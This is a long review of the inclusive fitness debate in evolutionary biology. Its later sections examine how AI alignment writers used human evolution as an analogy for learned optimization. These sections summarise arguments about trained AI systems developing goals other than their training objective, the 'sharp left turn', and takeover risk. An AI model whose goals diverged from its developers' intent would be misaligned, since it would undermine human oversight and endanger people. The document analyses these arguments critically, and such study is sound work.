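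An allele's success depends on who its carriers' neighbours are. An allele with a large effect on survival also affects how many carriers live near one another several generations later, and so changes relatedness. An individual can't adjust the relatedness that results from its ancestors' behaviour. When selection is weak, the allele has almost no effect on who lives with whom, so one can treat relatedness as fixed. Each individual then acts as if maximizing its own inclusive fitness, which an observer can calculate without knowing any genotypes.

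Using classes also clears up the case of the sterile worker. She has no offspring whatever she does, but under Lehmann and Rousset's measure her inclusive fitness depends on how she works. Males in their insect example do have offspring, but the trait under study has no effect in them.

"Maximize" here means each individual does the best it can, given what the others do. It doesn't mean the outcome is good for anybody. In the synergy game, birds that help 40% of the time average 3.84 offspring, but they would average six if they all always helped.

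Lehmann and Rousset argue that in a population no mutant can invade, a little more of any social behaviour shouldn't increase inclusive fitness, so rb − c should be close to zero. In the synergy game at 40%, for example, a little more helping has a cost of 1.4 and a benefit of 5.6, so rb is ¼ × 5.6 = 1.4, the same as c. The weak tendency for rb to exceed c in the studies Bourke reviewed is therefore what one would expect from populations close to equilibrium, and need not mean poor support for kin selection. Lehmann and Rousset advise field researchers to look at rb by itself to see how much kinship matters.

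They defend weak selection by pointing out that engineers landed people on the Moon using Newton's mechanics, which is also an approximation. The comparison is fair up to a point, but engineers could calculate the size of the errors in Newton's mechanics, whereas biologists rarely know how strong selection on a trait was when it evolved.

### Adaptations built by small steps

In 2016, Allen and Nowak took the stronger position that, because additivity is unrealistic, "there is no inclusive fitness at the level of the individual". On this view, if two sisters can drive off a hawk only by acting together, neither has a definite inclusive fitness.

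Birch accepts that the definition needs additive effects under the actor's control, but he thinks small mutations supply them. In his example of the alarm call, callers benefit less from the calls of others. If a bird calls with probability q + δ instead of q, the extra calls have effects on the caller and its neighbours that are proportional to δ. The non-additive effect, that extra calling makes a neighbour's extra calling less useful, is proportional to δ². If δ is 0.01, this effect is about a hundred times smaller. One can then measure a bird's inclusive fitness by the difference it makes when its behaviour departs slightly from that of the rest of the population.

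Critics could call weak selection an arbitrary assumption brought in to rescue two others. Birch answers that Hamilton had independent reasons for it, which go back to Fisher. Fisher imagined somebody focusing a microscope without knowing which way to turn the knob. A tiny turn improves the focus half the time, but a large turn will probably overshoot even if it is in the right direction. A mutation may affect many features of an organism at once, so its chance of being an improvement falls even faster as its size increases.

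Later theorists qualified the argument. Kimura pointed out that mutations with small effects often disappear by chance. Orr showed that early steps towards an optimum are larger than Fisher thought and become smaller as the population gets closer. Orr's result is consistent with Lehmann and Rousset's theorem, which is about populations already at the optimum, but it gives less support to using inclusive fitness for the early stages of an adaptation.

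Birch also gives a reason for preferring inclusive fitness to other measures that are also valid when selection is weak. Suppose that selection first improves how an animal feeds itself, then makes it give more food to relatives, and finally reduces the number of offspring it loses by giving. All three changes raise the animal's inclusive fitness. The second reduces its own number of offspring, and the first and third may not increase its relatives' number, so neither number is a standard by which all three changes are improvements. Birch claims only that inclusive fitness is the right standard for judging improvements, and leaves open how often selection produces them.

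Whether this approximation covers sterile workers depends on how they evolved. It applies if mothers' or daughters' genes made daughters slightly more likely to stay at home, generation after generation. Nowak and colleagues imagined a single mutation that stops daughters from leaving. If that mutation affected most of the daughters that inherited it, selection on it would not be weak, and one would have to track the allele directly.

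*Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* adds a practical argument. Suppose that opportunities to help are rare, and a biologist sees that helpers raise one offspring each, helped birds raise five, and uninvolved birds raise two. Then c is 1 and b is 3, and if helpers and the birds they help are full sisters, rb − c is 0.5 and helping should spread. A biologist who only compared helpers' broods with everybody else's would wrongly conclude the opposite, because many carriers of the helping allele received help but had no chance to give it. Counting offspring correctly requires knowing which of the helped birds carry the allele. Field biologists seldom know this, but they can usually estimate relatedness.

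Levin and Grafen also concede that biologists usually can't test whether animals maximize inclusive fitness, since that would require the same genetic information. Biologists instead assume it and test particular hypotheses about behaviour. The success of those hypotheses, on sex ratios for example, is a good reason to keep using the assumption. It is weaker evidence that the assumption is true, because a population some way from the optimum may still have more sons where theory predicts more sons.

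### Genes with different interests

All these arguments treat an organism as having one set of relatednesses. Grafen's proof applies separately to each "p-family", his term for a set of genes with the same pattern of inheritance and the same relatednesses. A man with one son and one daughter counts as having two offspring for his non-sex chromosomes, one for his X chromosome, one for his Y chromosome and none for his mitochondria, which children inherit only from their mothers.

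To see how these genes can conflict, suppose that the man could have one fewer daughter and in this way let his full sister have several more. Following a rare allele, as Hamilton did, gives a different answer for each place where the allele might be:

| Place of the allele | Chance that his daughter inherits it from him | Chance that his sister's daughter carries it | Nieces needed to outweigh one daughter |
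|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chromosomes | ½ | ¼ | More than 2 |
| X chromosome | 1 | ¼ | More than 4 |
| Mitochondria | 0 | 1 | Any number |
| Y chromosome | 0 | 0 | Makes no difference |

If the man gave up one daughter for three nieces, selection would favour the exchange through alleles on the ordinary chromosomes and in the mitochondria, but oppose it through alleles on the X chromosome. So there is no single quantity that selection on all of his genes would lead him to maximize. Grafen regarded behaviour as the combined result of selection on all the sets of genes.

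Biologists usually ignore this, because most genes are on ordinary chromosomes and selection tends to push them the same way. Levin and Grafen repeat an old metaphor, the "parliament of the genes", for the tendency of the majority to suppress alleles that harm it. If an allele on the X harms the rest of the genome, for example, alleles elsewhere that suppress it will spread. "The good of the organism" is then shorthand for the good of the majority of its genes. Suppression doesn't always succeed, since some alleles do get into more than their share of eggs or sperm.

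## 2019 to 2026: Rival candidates for what organisms maximize

Levin and Grafen kept Hamilton's measure and treated the cases that don't fit it as small errors. Fromhage and Jennions (2018) proposed a rival measure in *The Strategic Reference Gene*, which *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* published in 2019. It counts all of an individual's own offspring, including those it owes to its neighbours' help, which Hamilton's measure leaves out. They called the new total folk inclusive fitness, because textbooks often define inclusive fitness this way by mistake. They argued that theorists should adopt the textbook definition.

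### Offspring that need two birds

Fromhage and Jennions object that no part of an animal's reproduction is entirely due to others. A bird that receives food from a helper has more chicks only if it puts some of that food into making eggs. Selection can favour birds that use help well, but a measure that leaves out the resulting chicks doesn't reflect the improvement.

Their main example is a species in which birds form pairs, with one bird breeding and the other helping. A pair raises two offspring, and a bird without a helper raises none. The two birds in a pair have relatedness r. The first chooses its role, and the second must take the other.

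If the first bird breeds, both offspring exist only because its partner helped. Fromhage and Jennions take Hamilton's definition to exclude these offspring, which leaves the breeder with an inclusive fitness of 0. If the first bird helps, it causes its partner to have two offspring, so its inclusive fitness is 2r. A bird that maximized inclusive fitness would therefore help even a distant cousin rather than breed, although breeders pass on more of their genes. This is Creel's paradox. Folk inclusive fitness avoids it by giving a breeder 2 and a helper 2r, and 2 is larger unless the birds are clones.

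If an animal has X offspring and causes its relatives to have Y offspring they would not otherwise have had, its folk inclusive fitness is X + rY. Fromhage and Jennions think folk inclusive fitness settles part of the dispute that began in 2010. They agree with the critics that Hamilton's measure is a meaningful property of an individual only under narrow conditions, and with the defenders that organisms look designed to maximize some kind of inclusive fitness.

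### The strategic reference gene

Fromhage and Jennions start from the conflicts between genes in one body to explain why selection would produce animals that maximize this total. An allele on the Y chromosome could in principle spread by making fathers kill their daughters to feed their sons. Like Levin and Grafen, they expect most of the genome to suppress such alleles in the long run, and they invented an imaginary allele to work out what benefits that majority.

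The animal carries this strategic reference gene, which is rare in the population, follows the ordinary rules of inheritance, and rarely or never has any effect. One then counts the copies that exist because of the animal. Suppose a bird has two chicks and helps its full sister raise three extra chicks. Each of its own chicks has a one in two chance of carrying the reference gene, and each extra niece or nephew has a one in four chance, so the bird accounts for 1 + ¾ = 1.75 copies on average. Its folk inclusive fitness is 2 + ½ × 3 = 3.5. In species with two sets of chromosomes and no inbreeding, the count is always half of folk inclusive fitness, so whatever maximizes one maximizes the other.

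The gene must rarely have an effect because an allele that always has one makes relatives that carry it behave alike, which can change whether it spreads. Fromhage and Jennions call this the mirror effect. In their most extreme example, a bird that helps its sibling has one fewer offspring and the sibling has ten more, but if both help, neither gains anything from the other's help. An allele for always helping can't spread because the help benefits only siblings that don't carry it.

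An allele that makes its carriers help only when they are the older sibling does spread. A carrier is the older sibling half the time and loses one offspring. The other half of the time it is the younger, and it gains ten offspring if its sibling also carries the allele, which happens half the time. The average gain is ½ × ½ × 10 − ½ × 1 = 2 offspring. An allele that makes its carriers help only occasionally also succeeds, as in the earlier game with synergy.

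The general argument has the same form. If animals in a population could increase their folk inclusive fitness by behaving differently, a mutation that occasionally made its bearer behave that way would leave extra copies of itself, so the population would not be stable. Animals in a stable population must therefore already have the highest folk inclusive fitness they can, given what their neighbours do. Fromhage and Jennions describe this as a logical proof that needs no formal mathematics. The argument assumes that mutations with rare effects eventually arise, much as Levin and Grafen assumed that animals can mix any two behaviours at random.

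They also simulated populations of 1,000 in which siblings played a game with synergy like the earlier one. When the only alleles were for always or never helping, about 20% of individuals helped. When mutations could produce any probability of helping, the rate quickly rose to about 40%, the rate that maximizes folk inclusive fitness. The simulation confirms the reasoning for this game. It can't show how often such mutations occur in real animals, and Fromhage and Jennions didn't claim to have field evidence that the mirror effect has misdirected selection.

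David Queller, who had refereed the paper, published a commentary on it, *What life is for* (2019), in the same journal. Wild and West cite the commentary when they describe the proposal as a serious and unresolved challenge to inclusive fitness theory.

### Termite queens and drowning children

Fromhage, Jennions and two colleagues added further examples in a 2024 article in *Evolution*. As Wild and West report it, one concerns higher termites, whose queens can't reproduce without workers. If every egg is due to the workers' help, a queen's inclusive fitness is zero, and selection should never favour becoming a queen. In another, J. B. S. Haldane stands on a shore and can save only one of his two drowning children. He raised child A without help and child B with help from others. If B doesn't count towards his inclusive fitness, he should save A, although the help he received years ago doesn't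 affect how many genes either child will pass on.

Wild and West replied in *Proceedings of the Royal Society B* on 18 November 2026. They agree that these conclusions are absurd but deny that inclusive fitness leads to them. In their account, inclusive fitness excludes only the effects of neighbours who differ from the population average, and includes the help or harm that everybody can expect.

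Unusual help is stripped from a bird's inclusive fitness because relatives share alleles. If an allele makes a bird unusually helpful, its relatives are likely to be unusually helpful too, and the extra chicks it has because of them belong in their inclusive fitness. Ordinary help can be left in because it doesn't depend on whether the bird carries the allele. In most models of altruism, nobody helps until the allele appears, so all help is unusual, and stripping all help gives the same result as stripping only unusual help.

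For the breeding pair, Wild and West start with the average number of offspring that first birds have. If a share z of them help, the average is 2 × (1 − z). A bird that becomes more inclined to help loses offspring at a rate of 2 and gives its partner offspring at the same rate. Its inclusive fitness therefore changes by −2 + 2r for each unit of change in its tendency to help. This is negative whenever r is less than 1, so the first bird should breed. The table compares the totals for full siblings, with r = ½:

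| Way of counting | First bird breeds | First bird helps | Change from helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamilton's measure as Fromhage and Jennions read it | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Folk inclusive fitness | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Wild and West, where all first birds breed | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Wild and West, where half of first birds help | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

Wild and West's totals vary with the population, but the change from helping is always the same as in the folk count.

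Haldane's choice works similarly. A father who is more inclined than the average parent to save A gains one child and loses another he is equally related to, so his inclusive fitness doesn't change.

To answer the termite example, Wild and West imagine a queen and one worker trading places. If a queen with help has f offspring and relatedness is r, the trade changes the queen's inclusive fitness by −f + rf and the worker's by f − rf. With 1,000 offspring and a relatedness of ½, the queen would lose 500 and the worker would gain 500, so it is better to be the queen. They estimate that in a colony with N workers, the queen's inclusive fitness is about N times a worker's, so with over a million workers, each worker's is less than 0.0001% of the queen's. They use the trade only as an illustration, since castes presumably evolved from small differences between individuals.

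Hamilton's words favour Fromhage and Jennions's reading. He wrote that what remains after stripping is the fitness an individual would have if "not exposed to any of the harms or benefits" of its social environment. But researchers using the theory have not followed that instruction literally, and some of their models would make no sense if they had. Sex ratio models, for example, have to include the sons of other mothers, because a mother's sons compete with them for mates.

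Wild and West's own example is a model of young animals that leave home. Suppose that every group has the same number of breeding places, half of the young leave, and half of those that leave die on the way. For every 100 young born in a group, 50 stay and 25 arrive from elsewhere, so 75 compete for places. If the average newborn has one offspring, each competitor has 100/75 = 1.33. One that decides to leave has only a one in two chance of living to compete, so it expects 0.67, which is a loss of 0.67. The 1.33 offspring it would have had at home go to the remaining competitors there. Two thirds of those were born in the group, so they gain 0.89. Leaving more often therefore changes inclusive fitness in proportion to

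−0.67 + 0.89r

where r is the relatedness between a young animal and those born in the same group. Selection favours more leaving if r is above 0.75. Without the average competition from neighbours, neither number could be calculated.

### Help given and help received

Wild and West also argue that folk inclusive fitness meets neither of their conditions for a maximand, because selection doesn't always favour alleles that increase it and the individual doesn't control it.

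The first objection to the folk total is that it counts help twice, as Grafen showed in 1982 for E. O. Wilson's definition. In the model of leaving home, an animal whose relatives also tend to leave faces less competition if it stays, so the folk total rises by a further 0.89r. Leaving then appears worthwhile when r exceeds just 0.375.

Fromhage and Jennions had anticipated this. They recommend comparing an animal's folk inclusive fitness with what it would have been if that animal alone had behaved differently. An animal benefits from its relatives' absence whether or not it leaves too, so the extra 0.89r appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. They liken this to measuring how much a fertilizer adds to a plant's height. A researcher compares plants that had the same rain, and doesn't redefine height to exclude the effect of rain.

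Wild and West accept that the correction works in this case. But they see no point in adding benefits and then subtracting them, since the result is the inclusive fitness effect they had already calculated. They add that nobody has shown the correction always gives that effect.

Fromhage and Jennions also say that double counting becomes negligible for alleles that rarely act, while Wild and West say it doesn't. A small calculation suggests each is right about a different comparison. Suppose an allele makes birds help a full sibling on one occasion in a hundred, and the helper loses one offspring each time while the sibling gains 1.5. By Hamilton's rule the allele should decline, since 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, which is less than 1.

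| | Bird that is helping | Average carrier |
|---|---|---|
| **Cost of helping** | −1 | −0.01 |
| **Help given, times ½** | +0.75 | +0.0075 |
| **Help received, on average** | +0.0075 | +0.0075 |
| **Folk total** | −0.2425 | +0.005 |

For a bird that is helping, the help received is tiny compared with the other two numbers, and the total is correctly negative. For the average carrier, help given and help received are both rare and equally large, so the total is positive and wrongly predicts that the allele will spread. Folk inclusive fitness can therefore help predict what an animal should do in a given situation, but averaging it over an allele's carriers doesn't show whether the allele is spreading.

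The objection about control is weaker. Wild and West say that a maximand can't include offspring that depend on other individuals' unusual behaviour. Fromhage and Jennions answer that control need not be exclusive. If a result requires two causes, an animal that controls one affects the result whenever the other is present. They also rely on Okasha and Martens's point that only the differences between an individual's options affect its choices. Help that a bird would receive whatever it did doesn't change those differences, and neither does the population average in Wild and West's formula.

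These objections stem from a disagreement over how to credit joint results. Suppose two sisters drive off a hawk together, and each raises two extra chicks as a result. Wild and West divide the credit, giving each sister one of her own extra chicks and one of her sister's, so each of the four chicks counts once. Fromhage and Jennions credit each sister with all four, because none would have survived if either had stayed at home. The credits then add up to eight chicks, but they see no contradiction, since they never add up the totals of different individuals. Dividing the credit is useful for counting every offspring in the population once, while asking what would happen if one sister stayed at home is useful for predicting whether she will.

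### Definitions and predictions

Most of the dispute is about definitions. Both sides say that the first bird in a breeding pair should breed, that termites should compete to be queens, and that Haldane has no reason to prefer either child. Their methods give the same change, −2 + 2r, for the breeding pair. They disagree about whether the theory that gives the wrong answers is Hamilton's, but Wild and West don't defend the theory that gives those answers. Fromhage and Jennions agree that the same behaviour maximizes both measures when effects simply add up.

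Fromhage and Jennions also ask for little change in practice. They say theorists can keep using the standard methods for modelling traits that vary continuously, such as how much an animal helps. They advise field biologists to change the behaviour of one animal and measure the net effect on its own and its relatives' offspring. This is van Veelen's counterfactual method under another name. Making both partners cooperate in the experiment would be a mistake, because both might gain even if each would do better by cheating.

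A more substantial disagreement is about how widely the claims apply. Fromhage and Jennions say that their argument about stable populations covers mutations with large effects as well as small ones. Wild and West reply that a 2021 application of folk inclusive fitness, by Garcia-Costoya and Fromhage, depends on weak selection just as inclusive fitness models do. The application uses the population average to describe the state of every group, which is accurate only if selection is weak. This shows only that this application needs weak selection, and the general argument may not. The general argument still requires the right mutations to arise, and it is about where evolution stops, not how it gets there.

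The earlier game with synergy shows the difference. There, an allele for always helping spreads until a third of birds help. But once more than 20% help, a helper would have a higher folk inclusive fitness if it stopped, because its partner is likely enough to be helping too. Between 20% and one third, selection therefore favours an allele that lowers its bearers' folk inclusive fitness. Fromhage and Jennions call this a mirror effect rogue gene and accept that their measure doesn't predict its spread. They predict that mutations for helping only some of the time will eventually replace it and the population will settle at 40%, which is also what inclusive fitness predicts when mutations are small. The two measures therefore lead to the same prediction in this game, but that prediction depends on whether the mutations are available.

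### A colony as the maximizing agent

The termite example treats the queen and each worker as separate individuals with their own totals. Fromhage and Jennions thought the whole colony might instead act as if to maximize something, but that this was less likely than for a single body. Within a body, all the genes' products share the same cells, so a mutation can disable a harmful trait by making one protein bind to another. Colony members have less opportunity to interfere with one another in this way.

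A 2009 proof by Gardner and Grafen covered groups whose members are interchangeable, which excludes colonies with a queen and workers. Twyman and Gardner (2025), in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, extended it to such colonies. Their model has a fixed number of colonies, each with one queen and the same number of workers. Only queens reproduce. Apart from competing for a place in the next generation, colonies don't affect one another, so the quantity to maximize is the expected number of a colony's surviving offspring.

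Using Grafen's method, they prove six links between natural selection and a colony choosing the best of its possible bodies and behaviours. For example, if every colony is doing as well as possible, no allele frequency changes on average and no new allele can spread. If all colonies fall equally short of the best, frequencies still don't change on average, but some new allele could spread. If frequencies aren't changing on average and no new allele could spread, every colony is doing as well as possible.

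The proofs cover three assumptions about whose genes determine what the colony does:

- If only the queen's genes matter, the workers are in effect part of her body, as Nowak and colleagues had suggested in 2010. The alleles that improve the colony are in the individual that reproduces, so her relatedness to the workers is irrelevant. Twyman and Gardner include this case to explore the logic and don't consider it realistic.
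- If only the workers' genes matter, the queen must be related to them. Suppose that an allele makes workers build a better nest, and the queen has more offspring as a result. Those offspring can inherit the allele only from the queen or her mate. If she is unrelated to the workers, the better nest doesn't make the allele more common.
- If both matter, selection can improve the workers' contribution only if they are related to the queen.

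Relatedness need only be above zero for selection to improve the colony. Hamilton's rule gives the same result. A sterile worker has no offspring to lose, so her cost c is zero, and any positive r makes rb larger than c. Twyman and Gardner think this helps to explain why queens in many species came to mate with several males once workers had become a permanent caste. A queen with more sperm can produce a larger workforce, and the lower relatedness doesn't prevent selection from improving the colony. They don't apply the model to the origin of such colonies, when daughters could still leave and breed. For that stage, they accept the evidence that queens mated only once.

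The assumptions exclude most real insect colonies. If workers lay eggs or a colony has several queens, selection also acts between members of the same colony, and all six links fail. The only colonies biologists have described in which one queen has all the offspring are those of some stingless bees and ants. In many species of ants, bees and wasps, workers can lay male eggs, and many ant colonies have more than one queen.

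The model also leaves out the difference between sons and daughters, and therefore the conflict between queens and workers over the sex ratio. Twyman and Gardner note that this conflict could make the colony worse even at things its members don't disagree about.

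## 2007 to 2025: How AI writers made inclusive genetic fitness the objective of human evolution

The argument about AI is mainly about wants, which a biologist doesn't need to know to work out what quantity a bird acts as if it were maximizing. The argument grew out of evolutionary psychology, the study of how selection shaped the mind. Two founders of that field, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, wrote that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* quotes their explanation that selection cannot tailor behaviour to one organism's situation and can only spread tastes and habits that worked for earlier generations.

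### Cookies and condoms

*Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (Yudkowsky 2007) applied this idea to the sense of taste. Fifty thousand years ago, a liking for sugar and fat led people to the scarcest and most useful foods, but today it leads them to ice cream. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody deliberately trying to maximize "their alleles' inclusive genetic fitness" would eat a cookie unless they were starving.

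This doesn't contradict the biologists who think that organisms act as if to maximize inclusive fitness. A simple taste for sweet food, like a bird's habit of feeding any noisy chick near its nest, can have much the same effect as a concern for fitness, at least until sweet food becomes easy to get.

The post doesn't discuss AI. Its companion, *Thou Art Godshatter*, explains why evolution didn't give people the goal of fitness. Yudkowsky imagines creatures born knowing that fatty food usually helps them reproduce. They would eat it for that reason, stop if it no longer helped, and never invent condoms. He thinks such creatures are possible in principle. But long before any animal could plan for the distant future, selection had given brains rewards for things that tended to lead to offspring, such as sweet food, sex and helping siblings. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned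 how to get more of those rewards. This required only a small addition to the brain, whereas replacing all the rewards with a single goal would have meant rebuilding it, which an engineer might do but selection cannot.

### An optimizer that produced another

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, used evolution to illustrate a general problem in machine learning. Engineers choose an objective, which scores how well a neural network does, and a learning algorithm, which repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve the score. They don't specify the network's behaviour directly.

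Hubinger and colleagues call something an optimizer if it searches through possibilities for those that score high on an objective it represents internally. The learning algorithm that trains a network is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in very well but isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Most trained networks are like the bottle cap in this respect. But a network might learn to compare possible plans and choose the one that best achieves some goal. The network would then be an optimizer too, and its objective could differ from the learning algorithm's.

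They could differ because the learning algorithm selects a network by its behaviour, not its goal. Suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. A network whose goal is light and a network whose goal is pressing buttons will both press the button as often as they can. If the score depends only on the lamp, both get the same score, so training doesn't favour either one. They would behave differently in a room where the lamp had another switch.

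Evolution is the paper's example of this from outside computing:

| | Evolution | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| **Outer search** | Natural selection | Learning algorithm |
| **Its objective** | Inclusive genetic fitness | Score chosen by engineers |
| **Product** | Human brains, which can plan | A network that may learn to plan |
| **Product's own goals** | Food, friends, sex, children | Possibly something other than the score |

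On this account, plants only follow rules that selection has built into them. Humans also pursue goals, and few of them care about the frequency of their alleles. Hubinger and colleagues give the decision not to have children as a possible example of conflict between human goals and genetic fitness.

They also explain why selection would favour proxies, meaning goals that usually go together with fitness. One reason is that proxies take less thinking. A child who dislikes pain will try not to stub its toe, but a child who cared only about spreading its genes would first have to work out that the injury slightly reduces its chance of reproducing twenty years later. The other reason is that early humans could not have discovered DNA from what they saw and heard, so a brain that aimed at genetic fitness would have needed a model of DNA built from instructions in the genome.

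The second reason applies less well to AI, as Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge, because a learning algorithm sets a network's parameters directly rather than through a genome. Relatedly, Joe Carlsmith notes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that current AI systems learn early on what concepts such as honesty mean. Hubinger and colleagues warned in a footnote that they didn't expect the comparison to survive intense scrutiny, and offered it as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)".

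### The sharp left turn

Yudkowsky made much stronger claims in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where he and Soares work. He called our ancestors' fitness a "loss function", the machine learning term for a score that training is meant to reduce. He described it as very exact and very simple, and wrote that hominids in their ancestral environment were "optimized very strictly around this one thing and nothing else".

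He also argued from the timing of human history that an AI might behave as its makers intended for a long time, then stop doing so in several ways at once when its abilities grew quickly. By his rough figures, farming began about 40,000 years into a 50,000-year expansion of modern humans, and it did not break the connection between what people wanted and what spread their genes. Contraception and other new technology broke it in a short period near the end.

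Yudkowsky explains this by arguing that the world corrects beliefs but not goals. A hunter who is wrong about where deer go comes home hungry, but one who cares about the taste of meat and not about his descendants still brings home the deer. Training therefore improves a mind's beliefs and reasoning in ways that remain useful in new situations, but it does not favor any one of the many goals that did equally well during training. In his example, humans can reach the Moon with abilities that evolved for other purposes, but their concern for fitness did not carry over to new situations as those abilities did.

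In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares called the moment when this happens to an AI the "sharp left turn" and human evolution "the central analogy" for it. He argued that apes could not have eaten for the sake of their genes, because they could not reason about genes. Humans now can, but they still eat because they are hungry or because the food is good. He added that intelligent people are often keen to make their beliefs more accurate, but not to replace their enjoyment of a meal with a calculation of fitness.

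If AI systems are like humans in this respect, an AI could understand exactly what its makers wanted without wanting it too. Soares therefore took little comfort from language models' ability to answer moral questions. Chimpanzees learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but he saw no reason to think that, if both were made more intelligent, the chimpanzee would be more likely to replace its hunger with a desire for fitness.

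Yudkowsky and Soares brought the argument to a wider audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares illustrated the argument with food. A taste for sweet and fatty things once led people to eat healthily, but it no longer did after they invented Oreos and Doritos. He said that technology had turned a small difference between what people pursued and what was good for them into a large one.

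### The argument in steps

These texts share an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection optimized our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The minds that resulted do not aim at inclusive genetic fitness.
3. Therefore, optimizing a system hard for a target need not produce a mind that wants that target.

The conclusion is only that something can happen, and one example is enough to show that. This is roughly what Hubinger and colleagues meant by an existence proof. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a post that calls the broader comparison irreparably flawed, accepts a conclusion of this kind.

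Yudkowsky concludes that we should expect such a mismatch. One example can't establish this, since nobody knows whether humans are a typical case. His claim rests more on the reasoning about beliefs and goals, which doesn't depend on facts about fitness. If many goals produce the same behaviour in training and only a few of them are intended, an unintended goal is more likely, unless something in the training method favours the intended ones.

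In his other 2022 post, on whether humans maximize fitness, Soares thought people were confusing separate claims. One, which he hoped was uncontroversial, is that humans are not literally optimizing for IGF and regularly trade it off against other things. The more controversial claim is that if an AI's objectives included goodness in the way that human values include IGF, "the future would not be particularly good".

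His reason is that a powerful mind pursuing a nearly right goal can end up somewhere very different. He expects that most parents would still love their children if the children somehow exchanged their genomes for silicon. The parents would see little loss, but the genes would be gone. Soares thinks an AI might similarly invent "goodness-condoms", preserving something that accompanied goodness during its training while losing the goodness itself.

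This conclusion requires more than the two premises: the AI must be powerful enough to determine the future, and the difference between its goals and ours must grow with its power. Someone could accept that humans don't aim at IGF and still think that an AI with equally imperfect goals would leave people well off, perhaps because other parties restrain it or because it also learned to be kind. Soares considers the hope that an AI would learn kindness wishful thinking, but he left that argument for another time. The modest conclusion does not depend on whether he is right about how bad such a future would be.

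### Evidence that people do not aim at fitness

The simplest evidence for the second premise is that Hamilton introduced inclusive fitness in the 1960s, so nobody before then could have had it in mind as a goal. This establishes the premise if "aim" means deliberately pursuing the quantity itself, but people's ordinary goals may still add up to nearly the same thing.

Contraception is the example these writers use most. It shows that people want sex for its own sake, but it doesn't by itself show that they aren't trying to have many descendants, because a couple who have fewer children may be able to raise them better. The thread *I disagree humans don't optimize IGF*, in the comments under Soares's post on fitness, discusses this possibility. One commenter replies that wealthier countries tend to have lower birth rates, so having many poor children might do more for a parent's fitness, and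 parents who were really maximizing IGF would at least find that option very tempting.

Suppose a couple could have either two well-off children who each raise two of their own, or five poor children who each raise one. The poor children would give them five grandchildren, and the well-off children four. A couple who cared only about descendants would choose the five poor children without hesitation and feel they had done well by them. Most parents who recoil from that choice also care about something else, such as how happy their children will be.

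The contraception example also leaves out help to relatives. By Hamilton's rule, a person who has one child fewer can still increase their inclusive fitness if a brother or sister raises more than two extra children as a result. Some childless people help their siblings a great deal. But where almost all families are small, extra nieces and nephews are not making up for the children people don't have.

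Sperm donation is a clearer test, because it gives a man offspring with little effort and without having to raise them. If men wanted as many descendants as possible, they would compete to donate, and few would expect payment. A few men have fathered hundreds of children this way, and they are unusual enough to make the news. Donors are scarce partly because clinics reject many applicants and often limit how many families one donor can help. Still, most men never consider donating, which is hard to explain if they want many descendants. Egg donation is weaker evidence, because it requires hormone injections and a medical procedure.

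The remaining evidence consists of thought experiments. Soares asks whether his readers would give up their enjoyment of beautiful scenery for a mental module that served their genes better, if the trade didn't make them less attractive to mates. He also asks whether they would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used their atoms to spread their genes as effectively as possible. Someone who cared only about IGF would accept both offers. Most people presumably wouldn't, and even if they refused the second only because they were afraid to die, wanting to stay alive is a goal besides fitness.

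*A lot of people want kids*, in the online supplement to the 2025 book, responds to the point that many people want children. It imagines a safe treatment after which a child would have the same personality but no longer carry its parents' DNA. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that many parents would be thrilled to hear their children had received it, and that it would eventually become ubiquitous. They conclude that humans like having children and families but don't care about propagating DNA.

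These thought experiments depend on guesses about what people would choose. The guesses seem plausible for Soares's offers, which test whether people care about anything besides fitness. The DNA treatment is less conclusive, because people may care about passing on their characteristics without caring what molecule carries them.

### What the phrase refers to

The same writers use several names for the objective, and only some of them explain it:

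| Text | Words for the objective | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* | "Alleles' inclusive genetic fitness" | None |
| *Thou Art Godshatter* | "Inclusive genetic fitness" | Explains relatedness, and also refers to the number of copies a gene produces |
| Hubinger and colleagues | "Inclusive genetic fitness" | Equated loosely with the frequency of a person's alleles |
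| MIRI | "Inclusive genetic fitness", "inclusive reproductive fitness", "relative inclusive reproductive fitness" | None |
| Soares | "Inclusive genetic fitness" | None |
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | "Genetic fitness" | Treated as propagating DNA |

*Thou Art Godshatter* gives the most careful explanation. Yudkowsky gives essentially Dawkins's answer to Washburn, using the 95% of genes that people share with chimpanzees as his example of a figure that doesn't matter. He doesn't explain which offspring to count, a question that Grafen raised in 1982 and that Wild and West still dispute with Fromhage and Jennions.

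Elsewhere the phrase is shorthand that can mean the frequency of an allele or the number of copies of a DNA molecule, neither of which is Hamilton's measure. As *The Evolution Argument Sucks* points out, an animal could put several extra copies of its genome in each of its cells with few drawbacks, but it would not be any fitter.

Soares came closest to discussing the problem. In his post on fitness, he considered the objection that nobody can say whether natural selection "wanted" people to have many descendants or many copies of their genome. He agreed that the question is nonsense, because evolution can't want anything. This didn't reassure him, since an AI might decide that human wishes were also too incoherent to count as clear goals.

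None of the posts cites the biological dispute, and neither does the 2019 paper's discussion of evolution. The 2007 posts appeared before Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson's attack on inclusive fitness. By 2019 the dispute was almost a decade old, and the phrase "to a first approximation" was the only sign in Hubinger and colleagues' main text that the objective might be hard to state exactly.

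## 2023 to 2026: What the biological dispute changes in the AI argument

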